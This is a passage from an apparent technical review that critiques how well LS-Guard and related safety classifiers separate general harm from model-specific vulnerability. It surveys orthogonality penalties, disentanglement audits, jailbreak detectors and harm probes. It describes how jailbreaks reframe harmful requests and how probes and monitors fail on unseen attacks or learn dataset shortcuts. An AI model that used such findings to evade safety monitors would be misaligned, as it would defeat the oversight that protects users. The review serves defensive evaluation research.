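This experiment has limits as evidence about LS-Guard. Zhang and colleagues imposed orthogonality only when merging the adapters, so the adapters could not adjust to it during training. Their method also randomly reassigns coordinates to the adapters each time the network runs, so both adapters can write to every coordinate over the 40 steps that produce an image. LS-Guard's penalty instead pushes each expert toward its own fixed subspace.

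### Orthogonal sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder approximates a language model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which is fixed after training. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, represents one concept. The dictionary has more directions than the vector has dimensions, so they cannot all be orthogonal, but a penalty during training can bring them closer to orthogonal.

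*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) makes the best case for an orthogonality penalty. Suppose two features have length one and a cosine of 0.3 between them. Adding 10 units of one feature to the model's internal vector raises that vector's dot product with the other feature by 3, as if the second concept had become more active too. If the features are orthogonal, the dot product doesn't change. Reducing the cosines should therefore let researchers alter one concept without disturbing others.

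Miller and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 features for Google's Gemma 2 2B at four strengths of orthogonality penalty, including zero. They froze the dictionary and fine-tuned the language model with it in place. They identified 12 features for men's first names and swapped one for another while the model solved arithmetic word problems. Over 3,960 trials, the model used the new name 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest one. Its arithmetic accuracy did not differ significantly.

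This practical benefit came from orthogonality in training. But the features' interpretability scores stayed constant across penalty strengths, so the features became easier to manipulate without becoming easier to interpret. Miller and colleagues still had to find the 12 features and work out what they represented.

Such names can be uncertain, because a name that describes what activates a feature may not predict what the feature makes the model write. In one example from Miller and colleagues, the texts that most activated a feature were about aquariums and fish tanks, and the feature was labelled "Aquarium capacity or fish population size". When they inserted it in place of the feature for "Mike", the model solved the same problem about a character called Aquaman.

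The name swaps are also an easier case than a safety classifier. As Miller and colleagues note, changing a character's name doesn't affect the answer to the arithmetic problem. General harm and a subject model's vulnerability both affect whether a reply is harmful, and vulnerability presupposes a harmful request, so changing one without the other is probably harder.

Low cosines may not show that each feature represents a single concept. OrtSAE (2025) penalizes high cosines between dictionary directions. *MetaSAEs* (2026) criticizes this penalty for treating all pairs alike, and instead penalizes directions that a few others can reconstruct. The two criteria can differ considerably. For example, adding 25 orthogonal feature directions and scaling the sum to length one gives a direction that is entirely a mixture of them, yet its cosine with each is only 0.2 (about 78 degrees).

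*C²R* (2026) also uses geometry in its evaluation. It scores how far features are composed of one another by averaging each feature's highest cosine similarity with any other feature. Its method does slightly better than OrtSAE. But a method that penalizes cosine similarity will tend to score well on this measure whether or not its features have become simpler, much as LS-Guard's penalty tends to produce separate clusters in a plot of the weights.

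### What an inverted-U curve means

LS-Guard's scores rise and then fall as the orthogonality penalty gets stronger, which Liang and Liao take as evidence that moderate orthogonality disentangles the experts' knowledge. *ERMoE* (Cheng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar optimum for an image classifier with eight experts per layer. Its penalty keeps the directions within each expert orthogonal to one another but does not compare experts, so two experts could use identical directions without increasing the penalty.

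Cheng and colleagues varied the strength of the orthogonality penalty from 0 to 0.01 on a tenth of the ImageNet training images. Validation loss fell to a minimum at 0.00005 and then rose. They attribute the higher loss at weaker penalties to poorly conditioned directions and slower training, and the higher loss at stronger penalties to the penalty overwhelming the classification objective. At the chosen strength, the classifier reached 96.05% accuracy on a test with few training examples, compared with 95.35% without the penalty. They also infer that experts overlap more without the penalty from how unevenly the router uses them, which is only indirect evidence.

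A model with a single number and no experts can produce the same curve. Suppose the correct value of a weight is θ, and training on limited data gives an unbiased estimate of it with variance σ². A penalty of strength λ on the squared weight shrinks the estimate by a factor of 1 + λ. The expected squared error is then

(λ²θ² + σ²) / (1 + λ)².

With θ = 2 and σ² = 1, the error is 1 without the penalty, 0.8 at λ = 0.25 and 1.25 at λ = 1. The error falls at first because light shrinkage removes more noise than signal, then rises as stronger shrinkage removes too much signal. The best strength is λ = σ²/θ², which is 0.25 here and doesn't depend on whether the penalty separates shared from model-specific knowledge.

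LS-Guard's penalty also favors small weights, so it can act much like an ordinary penalty on weight size. To attribute the peak to orthogonality, Liang and Liao would need to show that an ordinary penalty, tuned equally well, does not produce the same gain.

A penalty can also change interference without much effect on accuracy scores. Miller and colleagues measured how much of the original solution's text remained after a name swap. The proportion was 0.763 without the penalty, fell to 0.746 and 0.730 at the two intermediate strengths, and rose to 0.773 at the highest. Arithmetic accuracy was about the same throughout, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily have chosen one of the intermediate strengths, which made interference worse.

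Some of ERMoE's experts have meaningful names because of the data they were trained on. In a version for brain scans, Cheng and colleagues pre-trained three experts on one type of tissue each: white matter, grey matter and cerebrospinal fluid. After further training, they tested the model on scans containing only one tissue. The router scored the matching expert highest each time, at 0.87, 0.79 and 0.91, although the white-matter expert also scored 0.54 on grey matter. The penalty applies to every expert in the same way, so it could not have determined which tissue each one represents.

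## Audits of representations trained to be separate

An audit of a system trained to separate two factors directly measures how much of each factor remains in the part meant for the other. Liang and Liao did not audit LS-Guard this way, but other researchers have audited systems with similar aims. One of these systems works inside language models and supplies features for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

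### Splitting a prompt's goal from its framing

An attacker can sometimes get a harmful request answered by presenting it differently. For example, the attacker might ask for a film scene in which a character cheats in an online exam instead of asking how to do it. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the goal, which is what the user wants, from the framing, which is how they present it. The paper's system, ReDAct, is designed to separate the two.

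ReDAct reads a vector of internal values from a frozen language model. One small network turns this vector into a goal part, v_g, and another turns it into a framing part, v_f. The main training loss is

L = L_contrast + 0.5 L_orth + L_recon.

L_contrast makes the goal parts of two prompts similar if the prompts have the same goal in different framings, and dissimilar if their goals differ. It does the same for framing parts, based on whether the framings match. L_orth is the average of (v_g · v_f)² over examples, and it can be zero even when both parts hold the same information. L_recon rewards reconstructing the original vector from the two parts. Farzam and colleagues also add gradient reversal, which trains an extra classifier to predict framing from the goal part or goal from the framing part, while the network producing that part is trained to make the classifier fail.

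ReDAct's contrastive term trains it to separate goal from framing using pairs of prompts that share exactly one of the two. To create these pairs, Farzam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite prompts, changing either the goal or the framing and keeping the other the same. This gave them 6,269 prompts, with 86,824 pairs sharing a goal and 89,419 sharing a framing.

### Measuring leakage with eta squared

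Farzam and colleagues measure leakage with eta squared (η²), the share of a feature's variance that is explained by sorting the data into groups:

η² = variation between group averages / total variation.

Suppose four prompts combine two goals with two framings. A feature has the values 1 and 3 under the first and second framings of one goal, and 5 and 7 under the same framings of the other. The overall average is 4, and the squared distances from it add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. The averages for the two goals are 2 and 6. Replacing each value with its goal's average gives squared distances that add up to 4 × 4 = 16, so η² for the goal is 16/20 = 0.8. The averages for the two framings are 3 and 5, so the same calculation gives 4/20 = 0.2 for the framing.

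The table gives η² for six of the eight models. Farzam and colleagues published two different sets of figures for Mistral-7B.

| Model | Goal part: goal | Goal part: framing | Framing part: framing | Framing part: goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
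| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B, main text | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B, appendix | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Farzam and colleagues conclude that ReDAct separates goal from framing, because each part of the representation is more strongly associated with its own factor than with the other. In Llama-3-8B, the difference is clear for the goal part but much less clear for the framing part (0.22 with framing against 0.18 with goal). Compared with Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-4B has a larger difference for the framing part (0.29 against 0.20) but a smaller one for the goal part (0.30 against 0.18). In the appendix figures for Mistral-7B, the framing part is slightly more associated with goal than with framing, which contradicts the conclusion for that model.

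It's also unclear how much of each value is due to chance. Averages of small groups differ even when the feature is unrelated to the groups. With k groups and n prompts, an unrelated feature has an expected η² of about (k − 1)/(n − 1), which is about 0.10 for 1,000 prompts in 100 groups. Farzam and colleagues generated up to ten variations per prompt, so their groups may well be small enough for this to matter, but they don't report the η² expected by chance.

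The chance level may also differ between goals and framings. Comparing the same factor across the two parts avoids this problem. In Llama-3-8B, the goal explains 0.37 of the variance in the goal part and 0.18 in the framing part, a clear difference. Framing explains 0.22 of the variance in the framing part and 0.18 in the goal part, so ReDAct has hardly concentrated framing information.

Farzam and colleagues write that ReDAct reduces leakage compared with random initialization, but they don't report figures for that baseline or results for a version trained without the orthogonality penalty. The contrastive term, gradient reversal or the language model's own representation could therefore account for any separation.

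### Sufficiency without exclusivity

Farzam and colleagues support ReDAct with several propositions. One concerns only the data, showing that the pairs preserve how often each goal and each framing occurs. The main result about the learned parts is that, with unlimited data, a flexible enough decoder and a contrastive loss that responds to ever smaller differences in similarity, the best solution satisfies

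I(G; v_g) = H(G) and I(F; v_f) = H(F).

H(G) is the total uncertainty about the goal G, so the first equation means that the goal part completely determines the goal. The second means that the framing part completely determines the framing F. Together, these conditions are sufficiency. Separation also requires exclusivity, which the proposition doesn't cover. Exclusivity means that the goal part does not reveal the framing and the framing part does not reveal the goal.

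A small example shows that the loss can reach its minimum without exclusivity. Suppose there are two goals, g = 1 and g = −1, and two framings, f = 1 and f = −1, and that ReDAct learns

v_g = (0.8g, 0.6f, 0, 0)

v_f = (0, 0, 0.6g, 0.8f).

The dot product of the two parts is always zero, and a decoder can reconstruct everything that depends on g and f. Two prompts with the same goal but different framings have goal parts with a dot product of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. For prompts with different goals, the dot product is at most −0.64 + 0.36 = −0.28. Goal parts are therefore always more similar when the goals match, which is enough to minimize the contrastive loss in the limit the proposition considers. The same is true of the framing parts by symmetry. All three terms are at their minimum, yet both the goal and the framing can be recovered from either part.

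This system would also do well on the leakage measure. If all four combinations of g and f are equally common, the goal explains 0.64 of the variance in the goal part and the framing explains 0.36. Each part is more strongly associated with its own factor, as in most rows of the table, yet a probe could recover the other factor perfectly. Eta squared measures how much of a part's variance comes from a factor, not how well the factor can be predicted from that part.

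Gradient reversal would penalize this solution, because the extra classifier could easily find the framing in v_g, but the propositions do not cover gradient reversal. Another proposition bounds leakage, which Farzam and colleagues define as the average squared dot product. Leakage cannot exceed the total loss divided by the penalty's weight, because the other terms in the loss cannot be negative. In the example, the dot product is already zero, so the bound does not protect against this solution.

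### Whether some leakage is necessary

Farzam and colleagues don't aim for zero leakage, because they think the representations of goal and framing can never be perfectly orthogonal. They argue that many combinations of goal and framing would not make a coherent prompt, so representations that have to reconstruct real prompts must reflect which combinations are possible.

This argument is wrong because two parts of a representation can be orthogonal even when some combinations of goal and framing never occur. Let v_g = (g, 0) and v_f = (0, f), and suppose the goal g = 1 never occurs with the framing f = −1. Then f = −1 implies g = −1, so the parts are dependent. But their dot product is still zero for every prompt, and together they determine g and f.

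A version of the argument holds for information. If the framing makes some goals more likely than others, a part that fully captures the framing also contains some information about the goal. The two parts must then share at least as much information as the goal and framing labels do. This amount depends on the dataset, and Farzam and colleagues do not estimate it, so we cannot tell how much of the 0.18 in Llama-3-8B's framing part was unavoidable.

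They also say leakage may be worth tolerating in practice because too strong a penalty could remove information needed for reconstruction or for detecting jailbreaks. This is plausible, and training ReDAct at several penalty strengths would test it.

### Using the framing part to detect jailbreaks

FrameShield, the detector built on ReDAct, compares a prompt's framing part with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags the prompt if its framing part is unusual. On all eight models, the version that chooses its layer using a small set of labelled prompts was more accurate than JBShield, an earlier detector based on a model's internal activations. On Qwen3-4B, for example, this version's accuracy was 0.89 and JBShield's was 0.70.

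Another experiment, more relevant to leakage, tested FrameShield on categories of goals left out of the reference set. If the framing part contained no information about goals, new goals should make little difference to accuracy. With the layer-selecting version, accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.81 to 0.59 on Vicuna-13B, but rose from 0.76 to 0.83 on Llama-3-8B. The large drops suggest that goals still influence the framing part in some models, although the new categories may also have come with different framings.

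### What an adversary misses

In ReDAct's training, only gradient reversal checks each part for the wrong factor. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how well this technique removes information. They trained networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary, the extra classifier in gradient reversal, was trained to predict the author's race, gender or age from the network's internal values. Their race labels were inferred partly from dialect.

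During training, the adversary's accuracy stayed close to 50%, which is chance level because the groups were balanced. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the adversary's architecture on the same internal values. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy.

| Main task | Attribute | Trained without adversary | Trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
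| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but much less than one would expect from the adversary's accuracy. Using a larger adversary, giving it more weight or training several at once sometimes helped, but none of these changes removed the attributes completely. With ten adversaries, the network could no longer learn its main task. If the adversary fails during training, that is therefore only weak evidence of separation, and an audit should train a new classifier on the representation afterwards.

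The new classifier can also overstate how much demographic information remains. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up co-written by Elazar, repeated the gender and age experiments and also tested the classifiers on text from other sources. After adversarial training, accuracy was above 53% on new authors from the original collection. On the other sources it was mostly within about three points of 50%, except for age on blog posts, where it was 55%. Even without an adversary, accuracy for age fell from 68% to 51% or less on the other sources. The classifiers had mostly learned patterns specific to one collection of tweets.

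Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, but Elazar and Goldberg had tested their race classifier on 166,000 new tweets. It was right 59.7% of the time, so the leak of race information was not limited to the original sample.

The same problem could arise in an audit of LS-Guard. A classifier might use quirks of the Aegis2.0 requests to identify the subject model from the central expert's output. That would count as leakage on that dataset, but it might not occur with the requests the monitor receives in use.

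### Audits of shared and private encoders

Most later audits test systems that split paired views, such as an image and its caption, into shared and private parts.

Sometimes no exact split exists. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Criterion for Controlled Disentanglement of Multimodal Data*, analyse this case. They look for a representation Z of the view X₁ that satisfies

I(Z; X₁) = I(Z; X₂) = I(X₁; X₂),

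meaning that it contains everything X₁ reveals about the other view, X₂, and nothing more. Suppose X₁ is the topic of a harmful request and X₂ is whether a model refuses it. Since refusal rates differ between topics, Z must distinguish the topics to keep everything they reveal about refusal. But a refusal does not determine the topic, so Z then also contains information that the views do not share. Wang and colleagues show that in such cases developers have to choose between capturing more shared information and admitting less private information.

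Even when a clean split exists, comparing the shared and private parts may not reveal leakage. *Unsupervised discovery of the shared and private geometry in multi-view data* (2024) points out that shared information can end up in a private part when the shared part has missed it. In LS-Guard, for example, a specific expert might learn signs of threats, a general kind of harm, while the central expert fails to learn them. The two experts would not overlap, so an overlap penalty would have nothing to correct. The 2024 paper's solution is to make each private part independent of the other view's original data.

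*Aligned, yet distinct* (Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2026) audited several methods on images of simple objects with captions describing their shape, colour and texture. The researchers removed the colour from the images, so only the captions contained it. The text's private part should therefore hold colour but not shape or texture. They then used linear probes to try to recover each property. Each had ten possible values, so chance accuracy was 10%.

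With 64 dimensions per part, probes recovered texture from the text's private part more than 90% of the time for all four existing methods. These included Wang and colleagues' method and the more recent RePercENT, which both use orthogonality terms. Vo and colleagues' own method, FAnchor, reduced this to at most 46%, and colour could still be identified from its private part with 100% accuracy. This is a large improvement but still far above chance, and linear probes may underestimate leakage.

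FAnchor does not use an orthogonality penalty. It pulls the shared parts of the image and the caption toward their average, and is trained to reconstruct each view from that average alone. The private part then only has to supply what is still missing, so repeating shared information there does little to improve the reconstruction. The comparison shows that orthogonality terms don't reliably prevent leakage, but not that they cause it, because the methods also differ in other ways.

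Leakage also tended to increase with the number of dimensions. Vo and colleagues suggest that spare capacity lets a part store information that it does not need. LS-Guard's specific experts probably have enough spare capacity to store general signs of harm too.

In theory, *RePercENT* (Rizou, Frossard and Thanou, 2026) should do better than it did in this audit. The paper defines an ideal objective that penalizes the mutual information between shared and private parts. It proves that the best split is also optimal for this objective when a clean split exists, and bounds the loss when one does not. But in training, the method replaces mutual information with a penalty on covariances between standardized features. This is essentially the batch penalty with the averages removed, so it misses squared features. The theorems cover the ideal objective, so they do not rule out leakage in the trained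 system.

Results are less clear on real data than on the simple images. Vo and colleagues also tested video clips with labels for things that were only audible, only visible, or both. For every method, the better the private representations predicted the labels specific to their own view, the better they also predicted the shared labels. In one clip, people had labelled the sound of wind as only audible, although the video also showed leaves moving in the wind. General harm and model-specific vulnerability are likely to be at least as entangled as the audio and visual information in these clips.

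An audit also needs a reference point. *FlowComposer* (2026) tested Troika, an image classifier with one branch for objects and another for their attributes. Features from the attribute branch identified the object 3.87% of the time on one dataset. There were many possible objects, so the paper describes this as far above chance. Features meant to represent both object and attribute identified the object 51.3% of the time, so most of the information about objects was missing from the attribute branch. Reporting both comparisons shows the extent of the leakage much better than reporting only one.

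Some recent papers still rely on geometric evidence. *Mixture of Probes* (2026) trains shared and modality-specific components with a loss meant to separate them, then reports that the distances between them increased. Like the t-SNE plot of LS-Guard's weights, these distances describe only the geometry.

### What supervision the successful systems had

The best results come from systems with additional information about the intended split. In one simulation, *IndiSeek learns information-guided disentangled representations* (2025) reports private features that depend only on the correct inputs. However, the simulation provided the shared features in advance, so the method only had to find the remainder, which was independent of the shared features by construction.

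An ablation in *MultiLoReFT* (2026), which fine-tunes low-rank subspaces for multimodal data, is more favorable to orthogonality. An orthogonality loss seemed to be enough for signals specific to one modality, even without a separate loss for statistical independence. The paper attributes this to each signal already having its own geometric structure in that modality's data. For labels that depended on what the modalities had in common, the method needed both losses. Orthogonality may well be enough when the data already keep the factors apart, but a developer of a safety classifier would have to demonstrate this.

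FAnchor was trained on matched images and captions, without the correct shared features or labels for shape, colour and texture. Its loss used the matching to determine what was shared. Vo and colleagues prove that this recovers the shared information under assumptions similar to those of Lyu and colleagues, but they give no guarantee for the private parts. ReDAct was trained with pairs for both of its factors, which is stronger supervision, but its framing part still contained a good deal of information about goals.

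LS-Guard's loss does not use the matching between its subject models' replies. It also does not use pairs of replies that are equally harmful but differ in whether they reflect a weakness specific to one model. Such pairs would be hard to construct, because someone would first have to know which weaknesses are specific to that model.

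## Probing and intervention studies of harm features in language models

LS-Guard's central expert is meant to learn what is harmful in general. This requires that a network can represent general harm in one place, separately from everything else it has learned. Several research groups have looked for such a feature in ordinary language models, many of them closely related to the frozen Llama model to which LS-Guard adds its adapters.

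Probing and intervention studies usually begin by computing a harm direction. The simplest method averages the model's internal vectors over a set of harmful prompts and subtracts the average over a set of harmless ones. If the averages are (3, 2) and (1, 2), the harm direction is (2, 0). The dot product of a new prompt's vector with this direction is the prompt's harm score. AUROC, a common measure of how well the scores work, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

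### Evidence for a general harm direction

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) computes harm directions for 12 small models from four families. The models from each family are a base model, an instruction-tuned model, and a version of the instruction-tuned model with refusal disabled. The paper fits the directions to 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca.

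The average AUROC was 0.982, while a random direction and several other baselines scored below 0.78. The directions also worked on two harmful collections that Llorente-Saguer had not used for fitting, and on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Every combination of collections averaged at least 0.961. Llorente-Saguer had also removed a punctuation shortcut beforehand. AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop and most Alpaca prompts don't, so checking the final punctuation mark alone gave an AUROC above 0.99.

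A harm direction can carry over between languages too. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, computed one from ten widely used languages, including English, Chinese and Russian, in versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used it to score prompts in 13 other languages, such as Swahili and Khmer. AUROC was above 0.85 for most languages and well above chance for all. A subspace of ten harm directions worked better and also beat a random direction whose threshold Aziz and colleagues had set with the same examples.

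The prompt sets are the same size in every language and are probably translations of each other, so any difference in style between the harmful and harmless prompts could carry over between languages along with the harm. Tests on two other multilingual benchmarks make this less of a worry for Gemma, whose best classifiers averaged about 93% and 90% accuracy. Llama's subspace classifier reached only 77% and 71%, even with one harmful and one harmless example from the new benchmark to set the threshold.

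Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, report that harm directions are very stable. They drew five random 80% samples of the WildGuardMix training data and used each to compute a direction for every layer of four models. Directions from different samples had cosine similarities above 0.97. But any two samples share, on average, 80% of their prompts. The high similarities therefore show that the data set was large enough to give a precise estimate, but they don't show that a different data set would give the same direction.

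As a control, Mohammad and Bayazıt replaced the harm directions with random ones. Their detector's average F1 fell from 86–89 to 77–80, where guessing would score at most about 50. The harm directions help, but random directions also contain a good deal of information about harm. A single direction also works better for some kinds of harm than for others. As a prompt passes through Llama, its harm score rises at 83% of the layer-to-layer steps for jailbreaks, 58% for social stereotypes and 49% for harmless prompts.

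In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the probes. If the harms had nothing in common, the probes should have pointed in many directions.

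That sounds like a discovery of general harm, but the probes had more in common than harm. All the harmful prompts came from one data set and all the harmless ones from another, Alpaca. Suppose each probe's direction is the sum of a part of length 5, which reflects any difference between the two data sets, and a part of length 1, which is particular to one kind of harm and orthogonal to the rest. The share of a single direction is then

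(55 × 25 + 1) / (55 × 26) ≈ 0.96.

A strong common component would produce this result whether it represented harm or merely the style of the questions. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on prompts from the same data and 65% on prompts from elsewhere, which suggests that style contributed.

### Two readings of the same layer

Llorente-Saguer's paper also contains the best evidence against treating any of these directions as the model's own concept of harm. A model produces one internal vector for each token in a prompt, and a researcher has to reduce these to a single vector before computing a direction, for example by taking the last vector or the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt.

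In the four instruction-tuned models, these two options gave harm directions about 73 degrees apart in the same layer. Each direction detected harm almost perfectly on the kind of vector it came from, with an average AUROC of 0.99. Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-vector direction and fitted a new one. AUROC dropped by 0.19 to 0.40 with last vectors but hardly changed with largest values. Each option therefore concentrates the information about harm along a single direction, which differs between the two. Llorente-Saguer concludes that probing finds a direction specific to the method and "does not isolate a unique computational feature."

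Part of the angle between the two directions may come from taking the largest value in each coordinate. If a prompt has the two vectors (3, 0) and (1, 2), this gives (3, 2), a vector that the network never computed. Llorente-Saguer also leaves open whether the two directions belong to one feature measured in two ways or to two features, such as recognizing harm and preparing to refuse.

Either way, the central expert could detect harm along one of these directions and a specific expert along the other. Both would then be detecting general harm, but even a penalty on the directions they read from would be small, because the squared cosine of the 73-degree angle between them is about 0.09.

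### Probes that learn the data set

A probe can also reach high accuracy without detecting harm at all. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the training collections. On two collections of harmful prompts that were not used in training, they classified only 0% to 43% of the prompts as harmful.

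Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out what the probes had learned instead. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on familiar data, mostly above 95%. They also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions to change the structure as well. The table gives the share of these harmless prompts that the probes wrongly flagged.

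| Model | Source of prompts | Harmless content, original structure | Harmless content, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The probes mostly responded to how a prompt was built. They also responded to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, such as questions about how to kill a Python process.

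The models may still have a feature for harm. The training data contained no harmless prompts with the structure of the harmful ones, so a probe could separate the two groups by structure alone. The collapse on unfamiliar data is also less absolute than it looks, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold. If every harmful prompt in a new collection scores 0.4 and every harmless one 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 misses every harmful prompt, even though the scores rank the two groups perfectly. Llorente-Saguer measured ranking, which may explain much of the disagreement between the two papers.

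Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect of data sets on a larger scale, with 18 collections of prompts totaling 105,000. The malicious prompts ranged from harmful requests to prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other material that a model processes. Fomin trained a linear probe on all but one collection, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each collection. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when the training data included prompts from every collection. The drop was 8 to 16.5 points across four models.

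Another linear classifier could tell which collection a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, using features from a sparse autoencoder. Since 11 of the collections were entirely malicious or entirely benign, recognizing the collection often gave away the answer. To find the features responsible, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, w, with its weight when collection i was left out, w₍₋ᵢ₎:

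retention = the smallest value of w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w over all collections.

A feature whose weight falls from 2 to 0.06 when one collection is missing has a retention of 0.03, so nearly all of its usefulness came from that collection. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in Llama, 14 (28%) had a retention of 0.5 or less, and Fomin calls these shortcuts. The share for Gemma-3-27B is 44%. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. Llama's would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

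Six of the 14 shortcuts were considerably more active on malicious prompts than on benign ones. Someone who looked only at which prompts activate these six would probably have mistaken them for signs of an attack.

Fomin also tried to remove information about collections by deleting the 16 directions that best identified the collection. This lowered accuracy on unseen collections by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Results for single collections ranged from a gain of 21 points to a loss of 34. Some of the directions that identify a collection evidently also help detect attacks. Adversarial training of the kind used in ReDAct did not close the gap either.

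LS-Guard could have this problem because all its training requests come from Aegis2.0. A quirk of those requests would help classify every subject model's replies, so training would push the central expert to learn it. Such a feature would be shared in Liang and Liao's sense, but it would not represent harm, and an audit that compared subject models would not detect the problem. LS-Guard's good results on three other benchmarks suggest that it does not rely only on such quirks.

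### What makes a jailbreak succeed

The specific experts need a different kind of feature, one that indicates which harmful requests a given model will answer. Models differ in this respect even when their training is nearly identical. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took base models that other researchers had trained on 25 data sets, with three random seeds for each. They applied the same safety training to each base model in two separate runs, producing 150 models, and recorded how often each model failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

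After correction for sampling noise, the failure rates of two models built on the same base model had a correlation of 0.984 across prompts. The correlation was 0.811 when the base models differed only in their random seed, and 0.779 when they also differed in their data set. So a model's weak points depend partly on chance in its original training run. But a correlation of 0.811 means that one model's failure rates account for about two thirds of the variation in another's, so most of what makes a jailbreak work was common to all these models. The models were small and had the same architecture and safety training, so models from different companies may have less in common.

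Some of the prompts combined one of 300 requests with one of 91 jailbreak templates. For these prompts, Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each request and each template. The difference between models with the same base and models with different seeds then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of what is specific to a model therefore concerns which template works with which request, and a specific expert that learned only a list of weak topics would not capture this.

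Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes on the internal activations of five models to predict which jailbreak attempts would succeed. Their dataset contained 10,800 attempts made with 35 attack methods. For methods included in the training data, accuracy was above 80% on three of the models and at least 70% on the other two. When they left one method out of training and tested on it, average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe, and some probes did worse than guessing.

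Kirch and colleagues infer that different attacks exploit different features, but grant that their probes might have missed a universal one. The probes' failure to transfer is ambiguous because a probe trained on nine attack methods can learn how those methods look, just as Wang and colleagues' probes learned the structure of harmful prompts. But if Kirch and colleagues are right, a model's weaknesses are unrelated, and a specific expert that had learned some of them would reveal little about the next attack.

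### Orthogonal directions that influence each other

Probing shows what information a model contains. To find out how the model uses it, researchers change an internal value and observe the effect. Much of this work concerns refusal. Earlier experiments suggested that one direction controls whether a model refuses, and *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) still describes that direction as highly consistent across tasks.

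Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They searched for directions with the desired effect on refusal instead of averaging over prompts. In every model, they found sets of up to five orthogonal directions where each direction, and every positive combination of them, influenced refusal.

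They then tested whether orthogonal directions act independently. For one refusal direction v, they found another, r, orthogonal to it. On 128 harmful prompts, they changed how strongly the model represented one direction and tracked the other through all the layers. Within a layer, changing the amount of v doesn't change the amount of r, because the two are orthogonal. But in later layers, intervening on either direction weakened the model's representation of the other.

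Even a simple layer can produce this effect. Suppose a layer adds the first coordinate of its input to the second, so (2, 1) becomes (2, 3). If a researcher sets the first coordinate to zero beforehand, the layer receives (0, 1) and returns (0, 1). The second coordinate of the output falls from 3 to 1, even though the two axes are orthogonal, because the layer carries information from the first axis to the second.

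LS-Guard's penalty compares only the experts' outputs within one layer, so it does not stop later layers from mixing those outputs in this way.

Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Let x be the model's internal vector at some layer, and let x′ be the vector at the same layer after an intervention on the direction μ. The direction λ is unaffected if

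cos(x, λ) = cos(x′, λ)

at every layer considered. Two directions are representationally independent if this holds both ways, so that intervening on either leaves the other as strongly represented as before. Unlike orthogonality, this is a property of what the network computes, and it takes account of nonlinear steps and of effects that build up over many layers. It also does not depend only on the choice of coordinates in which someone measures a right angle.

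The researchers penalized violations of this condition in their search and still found several directions that influenced refusal far more than random ones did, although the effect weakened with each additional direction. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on several at once had a larger effect than intervening on one. They take this as evidence of several distinct mechanisms. They note that the search used the same target responses for every direction, which may have kept it from finding mechanisms that differ more.

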